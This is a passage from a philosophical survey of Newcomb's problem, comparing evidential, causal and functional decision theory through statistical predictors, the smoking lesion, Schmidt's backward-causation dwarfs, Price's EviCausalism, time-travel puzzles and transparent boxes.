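A chooser in a minority should be less than 70% confident that the predictor is right about her, because a predictor can have a good overall record and still do badly with people in her group. The figure stays at 70% when her information gives her no way to tell one category of people from another. If she has definite opinions about how her group behaves, her confidence can differ sharply depending on her choice. In Neal's most extreme example, she should be 76.9% confident that the predictor is right if she takes one box but only 28.7% confident if she takes both.

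His strict condition fails there, but the two theories still conflict. On those figures, the box is full with probability 76.9% if she takes only that box and 71.3% if she takes both. EDT values one box at $769,000 and both at $714,000, while CDT still recommends both. EDT and CDT therefore disagree whenever her choice shifts the probability of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point, even if she doesn't regard herself as a typical case.

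Private knowledge is the greatest threat to the construction, as Neal acknowledges. Real people know a vast amount about themselves, and someone who thinks of a seemingly clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes may doubt that a predictor with a questionnaire could have foreseen it. A careful predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping his categories secret or making them narrow. Whether he would succeed is an empirical question, and nobody is likely to find out, for practical and ethical reasons. The construction is still a good answer to Mackie, because the situation is plainly conceivable. It also largely meets Bermúdez's challenge, at least for choosers whose knowledge is simple enough to model. Ahmed may still be right that nobody will ever face the problem.

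### From the lesion to the boxes

Neal argues that people who face this predictor should take both boxes, and he reaches that conclusion by small steps from the smoking lesion. In the first step, everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but does not cause it. Some people smoke because they reason as CDT recommends, and others abstain because they reason as EDT recommends. The lesion promotes both cancer and CDT reasoning but does not affect desires. A chooser therefore cannot tell from her cravings whether she has the lesion, so EDT seems to advise her to abstain. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway, because even if people who reason well get more cancer, reasoning badly would not protect anyone from it.

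Ahmed considers this kind of lesion absurd, because a lesion that really promoted smoking would also promote it among people who had never heard of the correlation, and the two rules agree in their case. Neal replies that we can stipulate everyone has heard of the correlation.

Suppose next that the chooser can pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion. Both theories recommend smoking once she knows the result, whatever it is. Neal thinks EDT would also recommend paying for the test, which he finds clearly irrational because she will smoke either way. But EDT recommends this only if she enjoys smoking enough. With the earlier percentages, and smoking worth 20 units, EDT assigns −20 to abstaining and 20 − 35 = −15 to testing and then smoking, so it recommends paying up to 5 units for the test. If smoking is worth only 1 unit, testing and then smoking comes to −34, and EDT recommends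 refusing the test even if it is free.

Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes resembles the second case. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a $500 genetic test that would tell the chooser what the predictor had relied on. If the predictor is right 80% of the time and fills half the boxes, EDT values staying ignorant and taking one box at $800,000, compared with $500,500 for buying the test and then taking both. The evidentialist will not waste $500, but she will turn down even free information because of what she would do if she had it. A causal decision theorist finds that no less strange than wasting the money. Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, answers that she faces different problems before and after the test, because her act is a symptom of what is in the box only before it. Assuming that this change cannot matter would beg the question against EDT.

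### One prediction for everybody

The last step before the standard problem is what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor finds out which choice most people in the population would make, without trying to predict individual choices, and puts the million in everybody's box if the majority would take one box. The choosers know the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice it would make.

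Someone who considers herself typical will treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she begins with both possibilities equally likely and takes one box, her probability that the one-boxers are in the majority is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. But what people actually receive is this:

| | Most people take one box | Most people take both |
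|---|---|---|
| Those who take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Those who take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, the people who took both boxes are $1,000 richer than their neighbours who took one. The argument from long-run returns relies on a contrast between one-boxing millionaires and poor two-boxers, which can't occur within one population here because if anyone has the million, everyone does. An evidentialist could still average over many populations. If half had each kind of majority, the average one-boxer would receive $800,000 and the average two-boxer $201,000. But that comparison mixes people whose boxes were full with people whose boxes were empty, which raises the old dispute about who should be compared with whom. The impersonal case makes the causal side of that dispute more appealing, since it is hard to believe that one resident of Toronto should give up $1,000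 because of what her choice suggests about the rest of the city.

Neal thinks voting has the same structure. A selfish citizen might vote because her voting is a sign that others like her will vote too. He then describes a voter who supports the liberal candidate. She is tolerant, which inclines people to the liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to the conservative. She regards her decision to vote as evidence about whether conscientious people in general will turn out, and most of them support the conservative. Under EDT, she should stay at home, because voting would be evidence of a higher turnout for the conservative. Under CDT, she may also have reason to stay at home, but only because one vote hardly ever changes the result and voting takes time.

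The standard Newcomb problem with categories adds individual predictions and a much more tangled set of common causes, including books, relatives, schooling and religion. A chooser cannot trace them all. Neal argues that she does not need to, because taking both boxes would be better under every particular set of causal connections, and so it is better when she does not know which set is real. This is the dominance argument again, and a convinced evidentialist will reject it at the same step as before. But given the sequence of problems, she also has to say where, between the lesion and the boxes, causal reasoning stops being good advice.

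### When the predictor is almost never wrong

A predictor that relies only on statistics has limited accuracy, because whether a person takes one box may depend on a memory that happens to surface or on her pencil breaking in the middle of a sum. Neal argues that to be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to measure her brain and surroundings in great detail and simulate her thoughts. Classical physics would allow this in principle, because the predictor could record the position and velocity of every molecule and calculate what follows. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of her brain and surroundings, and nobody knows whether an imperfect copy would be good enough.

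Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works as a mind does is a mind. The simulation is then a conscious being with the same thoughts as the chooser, and someone who is wondering about the boxes cannot tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the person, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Giving each possibility a probability of one half, and supposing that the simulation cares about the real person's winnings, CDT yields

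U(one box) − U(both boxes) = ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, as EDT does. If the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, the best plan is to take both boxes at random about once in 6,000 times, which raises expected winnings by eight cents.

On this account, people who are sure that they should take one box against a nearly perfect predictor are right, and their intuition doesn't count against CDT. But the account depends on a contested theory of mind. Someone who thinks a simulation would have no experiences knows that she isn't one, and Neal says she should treat its output like any other statistical prediction and take both boxes. He also admits that it is hard to say whether a model could be too accurate to count as mere statistics and still not be conscious. With such a predictor, the intuition to take one box would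 again conflict with CDT at high accuracy.

Neal also appeals to simulation in his reply to Ahmed's puzzle Newcomb insurance. The closed box contains $100 or nothing, and the open box is empty. After choosing, but before looking, the chooser must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, both theories favour betting that the prediction was right. But whatever the prediction, anyone who takes one box and makes that bet would have been $50 better off taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong. Likewise, anyone who takes both boxes and bets that it was right would have been $50 better off taking one and betting that it was wrong. Ahmed concludes that "you could have done better" is no special objection to EDT. Neal replies that a prediction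 based on statistics could not be accurate enough. A causal decision theorist who compares whole plans finds that whichever one she leans towards begins to look worse, so she keeps changing her mind and her final choice is effectively random. Only a simulation could predict it, and in that case both theories recommend taking one box and betting that the prediction was right.

### Whether weak correlations are a fair test

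An evidentialist may object that intuitions about a predictor who is right 77% of the time do not carry over to stronger correlations. Nozick thought it "crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct". *Newcomb University* quotes Ahmed's claim that one-boxing will enrich us "as surely as water will wet us, as surely as fire will burn", but a questionnaire on height and philosophy courses does not provide that certainty.

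The objection is risky for EDT, which recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, however weak or strong the correlation. Anyone who concedes that taking both boxes is right at 77% accuracy has given up EDT as a general rule. Ahmed can hardly concede this, since he argues against treating infallible predictors as special.

An evidentialist can instead deny that intuition favours both boxes at 77%. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 65% of subjects took one box when they believed the program was right about 92% of one-boxers and 83% of two-boxers. The stakes were around a dollar and subjects had little time to think, so the result is weak evidence about considered judgement. Shafir and Tversky attributed such choices to "quasi-magical thinking". They also studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both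 cooperate than if both defect. Some people cooperated when they did not know the other player's move, though they would have defected on learning it, whatever it was. Neal adopts Shafir and Tversky's explanation. An evidentialist would call this pattern sensible, since a player who does not know the other's move can still treat her own as evidence about it.

The objection is stronger where the correlation has no exceptions and involves no predictor. Neal's claim that near-perfect accuracy requires a simulation applies to anyone who forecasts a choice by reading the chooser's particles, but not to Suzie's bet on the state of the world in 10 million BC. No one computes her decision in advance, so there is no simulation that she might be, and CDT still recommends the bet that she knows will lose. A causal decision theorist can say that Bet 1 pays more whatever the ancient state was, just as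 smoking is more pleasant with or without the lesion. But a smoker with the lesion could have abstained without violating the laws of nature, whereas Suzie could not have taken the other bet after the same past without violating them.

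## The case that a choice can affect the hidden past

EDT and CDT recommend different choices about Suzie's bets and Newcomb's boxes only if the choice has no effect on the hidden fact. Most writers on both sides assume it has none. If they are wrong, and taking one box helps bring it about that the predictor put the million there yesterday, CDT also recommends taking one box, though for a different reason than EDT.

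An influence of this sort would be backward causation, in which the effect comes before its cause. Michael Dummett described a tribal chief who dances so that young men will have been brave on a hunt that is already over. David Albert and Barry Loewer think that present choices influence the microscopic past. Physical examples of backward causation usually involve particles that travel faster than light, or a spacetime that loops back on itself. Both seem to let a person interfere with her own history, and perhaps prevent the act by which she interferes. Jan Hendrik Schmidt and Huw Price defend a more modest kind, in which nothing travels back in time.

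### Predictors made of smaller particles

Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, imagines a deterministic world that obeys classical physics, in which a player finds two open boxes. One holds a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty, but a note explains that it contains a cheque too small for her to see, made out for either £1,000,000 or £0. She keeps the tiny cheque whatever she does, and has one minute to take the £1,000 before it burns. The note's writers have already predicted her choice, and made the tiny cheque out for £1,000,000 only if they expected her to leave the £1,000. Thousands of people play this game. Everyone who leaves the £1,000 collects £1,000,000, and everyone who takes it gets nothing more.

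The predictors are dwarfs made of particles called tinions. People are made of gigantions, which are so much larger that the dwarfs can measure their positions and velocities very accurately. A central computer uses these measurements to forecast every nuclear and chemical reaction, and therefore everything a person will do, for the next 24 hours. Beyond that, the errors are too large. The dwarfs write the tiny cheque exactly 24 hours before the player's minute runs out.

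The dwarfs can also affect the human world by nudging gigantions very slightly, but a nudge takes 24 hours and one minute to grow into anything a person would notice, such as a burning cheque. If nudges had noticeable effects within the period the forecasts cover, the dwarfs could falsify their own predictions.

This delay also keeps the player ignorant. Suppose her minute ends at noon on Tuesday, so the dwarfs write the cheque at noon on Monday. If they immediately send her a message about it, she will receive the message at 12:01 on Tuesday, too late to use it. She also cannot find out for herself, because no human instrument can detect a tinion.

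The same extra minute prevents causal loops. The usual objection to backward causation is that someone who could affect the past could prevent her own existence by arranging for her grandfather to die before her parents were born. In Schmidt's world, backward influences always go from the human scale to the dwarf scale, and reach back 24 hours at most. Influences from the dwarf scale to the human scale always run forwards, and take at least 24 hours and one minute. If the player's choice at noon on Tuesday affects the cheque on Monday, any result of that on her own scale will appear at 12:01 on Tuesday or later, so her choice can never undo itself. Schmidt admits that some other, undiscovered kind of backward influence might still produce a loop.

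### Two descriptions of the same events

So far the story shows only that the choice and the cheque could be perfectly correlated. Schmidt also claims that the choice influences the cheque, but he admits two facts count against this. No matter or energy passes from the choice back to the cheque, and both have a common cause, the arrangement of particles in and around the player just before the dwarfs made their prediction.

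He dismisses the common cause because, in a deterministic world, the complete state of the universe at any earlier time is a common cause of any two later events. If that were enough to show that neither causes the other, no event would ever cause another. This reply overlooks how the earlier state leads to each event. When someone strikes a match, the earlier state leads to the flame through the striking. In the dwarfs' world, it leads to the tiny cheque by a route that does not pass through the player's choice, which comes a day later. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept that the striking causes the flame and still deny that the choice causes the cheque.

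Schmidt relies more on how people who lived with the dwarfs would come to talk. He imagines replacing the friendly predictors with robots that kill a dwarf if they foresee the player taking the £1,000, and otherwise harm nobody. A greedy player who knows this takes the money and goes on trial for murder. His lawyer argues that his genes, upbringing and circumstances determined what he did. The prosecutor replies that nothing the player could see forced him, that he considered both options, and that determinism does not excuse anyone. The court convicts him. Schmidt thinks people hold someone responsible for an event correlated with his act only if the act caused it, so the verdict implies that the player caused a death that happened the day before.

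A dwarf technician would prefer what Schmidt calls the mechanical description, in which the arrangement of the player's particles caused the robot to predict that he would take the money and, a day later, caused him to take it. In the "anthropic" description, the player thought about the dwarf but wanted a new car, so he decided to take the money. As a result, the robot predicted this and killed the dwarf. The two descriptions agree about the path of every particle. Schmidt thinks the better one depends on one's purposes, and that judges, players and nearly everybody else would use the anthropic one because it explains the act by reasons they can understand. For ordinary human purposes, then, the choice affects the past, and the player in the original game should leave the £1,000.

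The trial is weak evidence for this conclusion. As Schmidt himself notes, someone could hold the player responsible without saying that he caused the death. A causal decision theorist could add that the dwarf was dead before the player touched the money, so refusing it would not have saved her. The theorist can condemn the player for being willing to profit from what he regarded as a killing, and still deny that he killed anyone.

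Ćirković and Cvetićanin, in *Backward Causation, Isolation and the Pursuit of Justice*, attack the trial in another way. The defence calls a dwarf engineer, who has predicted the jury's verdict and given the judge the prediction in a sealed envelope. If the jury convicts, the judge will open the envelope and read "guilty". The authors argue that this would vindicate the mechanical description, so the player should have gone free. The prosecution can hardly call the machine unreliable, since its own case assumes that the robots predicted the player correctly. It could call mechanical descriptions irrelevant to justice, but Ćirković and Cvetićanin think the court would then be judging people's capacities instead of their actions.

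The envelope adds less than they suggest. The court already knew that the player's act was predictable and convicted him anyway. If a person can choose freely even though the past determines his choice, then jurors can weigh evidence properly even though the past determines their verdict. The objection works only against someone who excuses the player because he was predictable, and Schmidt's prosecutor does not excuse him.

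Even without backward causation, a causal decision theorist might leave the £1,000. The dwarfs' computer simulates every particle in the player's brain, so if Neal is right about simulations, it may contain a conscious copy of her. She cannot be sure that she isn't the copy, whose choice affects the tiny cheque through ordinary forward causation.

### Whether such predictors could exist

Schmidt lists four requirements. The dwarfs must observe accurately and completely enough to predict the player's actions 24 hours ahead. They must finish their calculations quickly or look up the answer in a book of precomputed results. Their effect on gigantions must be too weak to upset their forecasts within 24 hours. It must also be strong enough to eventually produce something on the human scale, though the story would work just as well if this took much longer than 24 hours and one minute.

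Schmidt believed he had shown that accurate enough local measurements could, under reasonable conditions, predict any event in a Newtonian world of point particles. He thought something similar was plausible for electromagnetism under special relativity. But he had not proved that any beings could satisfy all four requirements, and he conceded that an explicit construction "remains to be given". The story is also harder to apply to our own world, because physicists usually interpret quantum theory as indeterministic. Schmidt argues that the story shouldn't be ruled out, because the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation is deterministic.

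Ćirković and Cvetićanin doubt that the dwarfs could predict a person as astronomers predict planets. Planets are easy to predict because the solar system is isolated. Other stars are at least 10,000 times farther away than the planets are from one another. A person, however, is in constant contact with her surroundings. For example, the condition of the bed she slept in depends on what she did the evening before, and her dinner depended on a cook. In Newtonian physics, gravity also acts instantly over any distance, so a complete calculation would have to include every particle in an infinite universe.

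According to relativity, no influence travels faster than light, so the dwarfs don't need such a huge survey. Only things within 24 light-hours, a few times the size of the solar system, could affect the player before she chooses. But data from the edge of that region take 24 hours to arrive, which leaves no time to calculate anything. Waiting for more data leaves the dwarfs less time to use them, so they may not be able to both observe enough and calculate fast enough. The problem is worse in Schmidt's story, where the dwarfs write the cheque at the start of the 24 hours, when they have up-to-date information only about their immediate surroundings.

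Schmidt could reply that the dwarfs can ignore the faintest influences. If a dwarf's nudge changes nothing noticeable within 24 hours, a disturbance from space that is no stronger should not either. The dwarfs also need to predict only one simple choice, and Schmidt thinks it would be enough for them to recognise a few situations whose outcomes they had calculated in advance. Someone set on winning the million may leave the £1,000 whatever reaches her from beyond the planets. Still, nobody has shown that the dwarfs could foresee all the stronger influences. Ćirković and Cvetićanin found no direct inconsistency in the story, but thought it would have to become more complicated to remain viable.

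### Lewis and the crystal ball

The mechanical and anthropic descriptions agree about every particle, so more physics would not settle whether the player affects the cheque. The answer depends on what it takes for one event to cause another. Price approaches this question through a conflict he finds between Lewis's views on causation and his views on chance.

Lewis held that a person who knows the chance of an event should normally be exactly that confident that it will happen. He called this the Principal Principle and made an exception for evidence he considered inadmissible, such as a reliable crystal ball's report of how a chance process will turn out. Lewis thought that someone who learns a fair coin will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses would make an "obvious blunder" if she remained only 50% confident of heads.

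Price imagines that God offers someone a free bet on a fair coin:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| She bets on heads | $100 | $0 |
| She bets on tails | $0 | $50 |

Going by the chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. Then Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully tells her that the coin lands tails 99% of the time when she bets. A bet on heads is now worth 0.01 × $100 = $1, and a bet on tails is worth 0.99 × $50 = $49.50. Lewis's exception for crystal balls implies that she should bet on tails.

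Price next allows her to decline the bet. If she does, she gets nothing and the coin is equally likely to land heads or tails. Satan's information now concerns what will happen if she bets. CDT must use credences that are not conditional on the act, and Price thinks the only ones available are 50% for heads and 50% for tails, which make heads the better bet. This leaves Lewis with three options. He can recommend heads in both versions and ignore the crystal ball. He can recommend tails in both and let her be guided by what her act is evidence for, which CDT forbids. Or he can recommend tails when she has to bet and heads when she may decline, although nobody would want to decline a free bet.

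The second version may be less of a problem for CDT than Price thinks. If b is her probability that she will bet, her overall credence in tails is 0.5 + 0.49b. Tails is the better bet when this exceeds two thirds, which happens once b is above about 34%. Since the bet is free, she should be almost certain that she will take it, and CDT will then recommend tails. Price can reply that, on his view, a person has no credences about her own act while she is deciding, but many causal decision theorists think she can.

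He has another version that avoids this difficulty. A closed box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. The chooser can take only the box, or the box and an additional $1,000. According to the crystal ball, the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take only the box and heads for 99% of people who take both. These figures match Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, so EDT recommends taking only the box. If her choice has no effect on the coin, CDT seems to recommend taking both. Yet the evidence comes from the kind of source Lewis told people to trust over known chances.

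A causal decision theorist might follow the crystal ball when betting on the coin but not when choosing boxes. Someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads, but someone who takes one box and finds the million would, on the usual reading of counterfactuals, have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. This difference is real, but CDT still needs a rule for when to use news from the future. Lewis set such cases aside as "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

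Price imagined a "mad-dog objectivist" who bets on heads despite Satan's tip, because the coin is fair and heads pays more. He expected causal decision theorists to find this figure embarrassing. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) suggest a more stubborn response, which is to accept the embarrassment, just as people who take both boxes accept that they will probably not get the million. They compare the objectivist to a person who rejects superstition, walks under a ladder, then falls over and loses her keys down a drain. She looks absurd, especially to a superstitious friend, but she has not been irrational.

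The comparison makes the objectivist's position look better than it is, because the person under the ladder had no reason to expect an accident, whereas someone who bets on heads has excellent reason to expect to lose. Over 1,000 rounds she can expect to win about $1,000, compared with $49,500 for someone who bets on tails. Bourne and Caddick Bourne show that a causal decision theorist can be consistent about crystal balls and Newcomb's boxes. But to do this in their way, Lewis would have had to give up a view about crystal balls that is far more widely shared than his view about the boxes.

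### Causation from the chooser's standpoint

Price's remedy begins with the philosopher Ned Hall's proposal to treat chance as an expert on how much confidence the evidence justifies. If a trustworthy crystal ball shows that the coin will land tails, the chance of tails given that evidence is high, so the Principal Principle needs no exception. Lewis and Hall would bet the same way and differ only over whether to say the coin's chances are still even.

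Price treats causation similarly. On his view, which he calls EviCausalism, B causally depends on A if an expert deciding whether to do A would give B a different probability on the supposition that she does A. If a seer has filled Newcomb's boxes, taking one box makes the million more likely from the chooser's standpoint, so the million causally depends on her choice. CDT then recommends taking one box, as EDT does. Price also rejects the counterfactual that two-boxers rely on, and says instead that a person who took one box would have received only $1,000 if she had taken both.

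Price denies that this implies people can rid themselves of the smoking lesion by not smoking, and uses random assignment to explain why. Suppose that a random device decides who smokes. In the invented population described earlier, half of the smokers and half of the abstainers would then have the lesion, and 35% of each group would get cancer, so abstaining would no longer be a sign of good health. Price thinks a person who is deciding for herself should treat her act in the same way, as if nothing earlier had influenced it. Smoking is then no evidence of cancer from her standpoint, and EDT, like CDT, recommends that she smoke.

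A seer who foresees the result of the random device would still fill the boxes correctly, so the correlation would remain and Price recommends taking one box. He expects more realistic predictors to fail this test, and there he recommends taking both. Neal's statistical predictor is one that fails. In the two-group example, it puts the million in the box for about 311 people in 1,000. If a random device chose for them, about 31% of both one-boxers and two-boxers would find the million, so taking one box would be worth $311,000 on average and taking both would be worth $312,000. Price therefore agrees with Neal about this predictor, even though it is right 77% of the time when people choose for themselves.

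In the cases from classical physics, by contrast, the correlation would remain if a coin toss decided the choice. Schmidt's dwarfs track the particles in the coin as well as those in the player's brain, so their prediction would still be right. If determinism is true, the ancient state of the world determined how Suzie would move her hand, whether she deliberates or tosses a coin. Price's criterion therefore implies that she should take Bet 2, and that her choice affects whether P is true.

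Price bases this treatment of a person's own acts on the authority she has over them while she is deciding. If she learned a fact supposedly correlated with taking one box, she could take both boxes and break the correlation. She therefore cannot coherently regard her choice as correlated with anything she could find out before making it. Her choice may still be correlated with something she cannot find out, as it is with the dwarfs' cheque, and Price counts any such correlation as causal. Exactly what she must be unable to learn is a large, separate question.

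### Whether this only renames causation

A causal decision theorist will probably object that Price has changed the meaning of "effect". Calling the million an effect of the choice does not change whether it is in the box, so if taking one box was wrong before, it is still wrong under the new description.

Price would accept either of two positions from his opponents. They can say that the choice does not cause the million, provided they accept that CDT gives bad advice in this unusual case. Or they can keep CDT without exceptions and say that the causal facts are unusual. He thinks they should take one box either way. He objects to keeping both the ordinary notion of causation and CDT's claim to apply everywhere, unless his opponents can explain why that notion should govern choice. Lewis made the same demand of rival theories of chance, saying that nothing deserved the name "chance" unless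 knowing about it could rationally constrain a person's confidence.

Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, develop this demand with another of Dummett's examples. A man discovers that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu suppose that each "Click!" costs him two pence, less than his bills cost him on average. Because the envelope is already on the table, saving the two pence dominates, and he faces a Newcomb problem. In 1954 Dummett called the link "quasi-causation", because he thought real causes never come after their effects. By 1964 he had dropped the "quasi", but he still thought it could make sense to act for the sake of the past.

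According to Price and Liu, the example puts causal decision theorists in a dilemma. If they define causation without mentioning rational choice, for instance by requiring causes to come before their effects, they have to explain why a man who has escaped bills for months should base his choice on that requirement. If they instead define causes as whatever it is rational to use as means, they cannot appeal to causation to show that "Click!" is a waste of money, because they have to know whether saying it is rational before they can say whether it is a cause.

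The usual answer, that the man would have found the same letter in the envelope if he had kept quiet, assumes the counterfactual in dispute, and Dummett thought that ordinary ways of judging counterfactuals fail in such cases. A causal decision theorist can appeal instead to cases where acting on the evidence seems plainly pointless. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow describes two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always contain the same amount. If a predictor who is certain to be right expected the chooser to take Lefty, both contain $100. If he expected her to take Righty, both contain $10. Lefty is worth $100 according to EDT and Righty $10, so an evidentialist would pay up to $90 to take Lefty, though anyone who could see inside the boxes would know that the payment gained her nothing. According to CDT, the boxes are equally good. Gallow thinks that people who favour Lefty are confusing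 control over what they will have reason to believe with control over what is in the boxes.

If the predictor is a seer, Price would have to say that the chooser's decision really controls what is in both boxes. Some people will find that easier to believe of Newcomb's original boxes than of these, though both cases have the same kind of correlation.

The complaint about renaming is partly right. Price defines causal dependence by what a rational evidential chooser would believe, so he cannot use the claim that the choice causes the million as a further argument for taking one box. Anyone who doubts that she should be guided by the evidence will also doubt the definition. But Price does more than rename, because his test of random assignment changes the advice. An evidentialist who puts Neal's 77% directly into the formula takes one box, while Price takes both. They differ because of his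 view of what a person may treat as evidence while deciding, and an evidentialist could adopt that view without mentioning causes.

Another worry about defining causation by reference to choosers is that causes existed long before choosers did. Price agrees that they did, and says the same of chance. Lewis thought chances existed before anyone had degrees of confidence, but still explained chance by the confidence it would justify.

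### Foreknowledge and time travel

The crystal-ball cases do involve backwards causation, because Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of the future that is caused by the future events themselves. It doesn't follow that a chooser with foreknowledge can use it to affect anything else.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss a puzzle that Lewis considered in a 1982 letter. A knight can spend everything he has on armour, which would greatly improve his chances in tomorrow's battle. In Nikk Effingham's version, the armour would raise his chance of survival from 50% to 99%. A crystal ball then shows him that he will survive, but not whether he bought the armour. Effingham thinks he should save his money. Lewis said he had no idea, and that there were "excellent reasons both ways".

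The case is less like Newcomb's problem than it seems. Someone who takes one box leaves $1,000 behind, whereas a knight who goes without armour and survives keeps both his life and his money. The news that he survives may also be a sign that he buys the armour. If he first thought he was equally likely to buy it or not, learning that he survives raises the probability that he buys it to 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.25), or about 66%. He therefore cannot simply treat the crystal ball's report as a reason to skip the armour.

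Effingham argues that CDT itself should recommend the evidentialist's choice in cases of time travel. In one of his examples, a treasure hunter may keep whatever she digs up, and she badly wants a certain statue. A newspaper from tomorrow reports that a person with one thumb found it, but everybody at the dig appears to have two. Effingham thinks she should cut off one of her thumbs with the hedge clippers she has with her. In another example, a man's future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and reports a nuclear war. Since nobody can change the past, Effingham recommends arranging an explanation for the report that doesn't involve a real war, by deceiving the man into believing that there has been one, poisoning him with polonium and sending him back in time.

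Effingham's argument relies on a bet. A time traveller sets out to kill his own grandfather in 1930, before the grandfather had any children. The traveller is healthy and determined, and a bookmaker offers ten million to one that he will succeed. Nobody should take the bet, because success is impossible. His gun will jam, or he will trip. Effingham concludes that, for the purposes of rational choice, an outlandish coincidence is always closer than an impossibility. Choices in time-travel cases can then make a difference to events they have no physical connection with, and he thinks CDT should take account of this.

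Bourne and Caddick Bourne accept for the sake of argument that impossible outcomes are remote, but deny that this supports cutting off a thumb. If the finder has one thumb, the treasure hunter cannot find the statue while she still has two. It does not follow that she would find it if she cut one off, because someone else with one thumb might. We can rule this out only by supposing that everyone else has two thumbs. But if we hold that fixed along with the newspaper report, we have already assumed that she finds the statue. She can then carry on digging and regret that she will somehow lose a thumb. The objection is convincing, because losing a thumb does not help her search.

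They also describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor receives an accurate record from the future of how many boxes the chooser takes. Her act then affects whether the million is in the box through a signal that travels back in time, which never happens with Schmidt's dwarfs. Even here they think a causal decision theorist could reasonably try to take both boxes. They reason that if the million is there, some accident must be about to stop her from taking the second box, and at least she will not have given up $1,000 deliberately. This is hard to accept as advice from CDT, because a person who believes that taking both boxes would cause the predictor to leave the million out has an ordinary causal reason to take one.

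In one of Gallow's cases, a warning from the future makes backward causation appear to occur. On Christmas Eve there are two gifts under the tree, one for the chooser and one for her sister. Santa has put a toy in one and coal in the other. The chooser has a decorative sticker to put on either gift, which doesn't affect who opens it. An oracle who can see the future tells her that the gift she puts the sticker on will contain the toy. Given this, putting the sticker on her own gift is conclusive evidence that the toy is hers. Gallow reports Roberts's argument that doing so would cause Santa to have given her the toy.

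Gallow assumes that this is wrong, and an example with invented numbers supports him. Suppose 100 choosers are in this position, Santa gave half of them the toy, and each tosses a coin to decide where to put her sticker. The oracle truthfully tells each one what the stickered gift contains.

| | Sticker on her own gift | Sticker on her sister's gift |
|---|---|---|
| Santa gave her the toy | 25 people, told "toy" | 25 people, told "coal" |
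| Santa gave her coal | 25 people, told "coal" | 25 people, told "toy" |

Among the 50 people who heard "toy", everyone who put the sticker on her own gift has the toy, and everyone who put it on her sister's has coal. But the stickers did not affect where the toys are. If one of the lucky 25 had put her sticker on her sister's gift instead, she would still have had the toy, and the oracle would have said "coal". The correlation appears only because we selected people who heard the same message. It survives random assignment, however, so Price's criterion seems to count the sticker as a cause of Santa's decision. On the ordinary understanding of causation, CDT ranks the two placements equally.

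## The case for choosing a policy rather than a single act

Price gets CDT to recommend one box by counting the million as an effect of the choice. Another way is to reconsider what the chooser is choosing, which is usually taken to be a single act of her own. If a predictor has already worked through her reasoning, the same reasoning takes place twice, and she can hardly suppose that it ends one way in her head and another way in his. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) builds a theory of rational choice on this idea.

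Under functional decision theory (FDT), a chooser treats her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and picks the output that would have the best results, counting its results everywhere the procedure runs. The procedure is a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. A policy assigns an act to each thing she might observe. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which she chooses a whole policy. They mostly work with a version in which she chooses a single act at a time, because they think the two differ only in some problems with several choosers.

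### Dependence through a shared procedure

If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe each add 6288 and 1048, anyone who sees 7336 on the first can be confident that the second shows the same number, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. The calculators need no shared history, since aliens who discovered arithmetic on their own would build machines that gave the same sum. A coincidental match, such as both calculators being pink, doesn't count, because the second would still have been pink if the first had been green.

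Let O(A) be the proposition that the chooser's procedure outputs A in her present situation. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, gives a formula for FDT that, in the notation used earlier, comes to

F(A) = Σ P(O(A) → S) × u(A & S)

EDT weights the outcomes by P(S | A) and CDT by P(A → S). FDT also uses CDT's conditional, but replaces A with the fact that the agent's decision procedure outputs A. If a predictor who is right 99% of the time has modelled the procedure, his prediction depends on its output, so FDT values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, just as EDT does. But in the smoking lesion case, FDT agrees with CDT. Whether the smoker has the lesion does not depend on what her procedure outputs, so her risk of cancer is the same either way, and she should smoke.

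Yudkowsky and Soares support this combination by asking which promises a causal decision theorist would want to be bound by. She would sign a contract to take one box before the predictor makes his forecast, because signing would cause him to leave the million. She would refuse to sign a contract never to smoke, because it would not protect her from cancer. The two problems therefore differ by her own causal standards, though CDT treats them alike when she has to choose.

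FDT disagrees with both EDT and CDT when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor leaves the million only if he expects the chooser to take just that box when she sees the money, and she does see it. EDT and CDT both recommend taking the extra $1,000 as well. FDT recommends leaving it, because a chooser whose procedure is to take both boxes when she sees the million will nearly always find that box empty. FDT can therefore disagree with CDT even when the chooser knows the hidden factor, whereas EDT and CDT disagree only when she doesn't.

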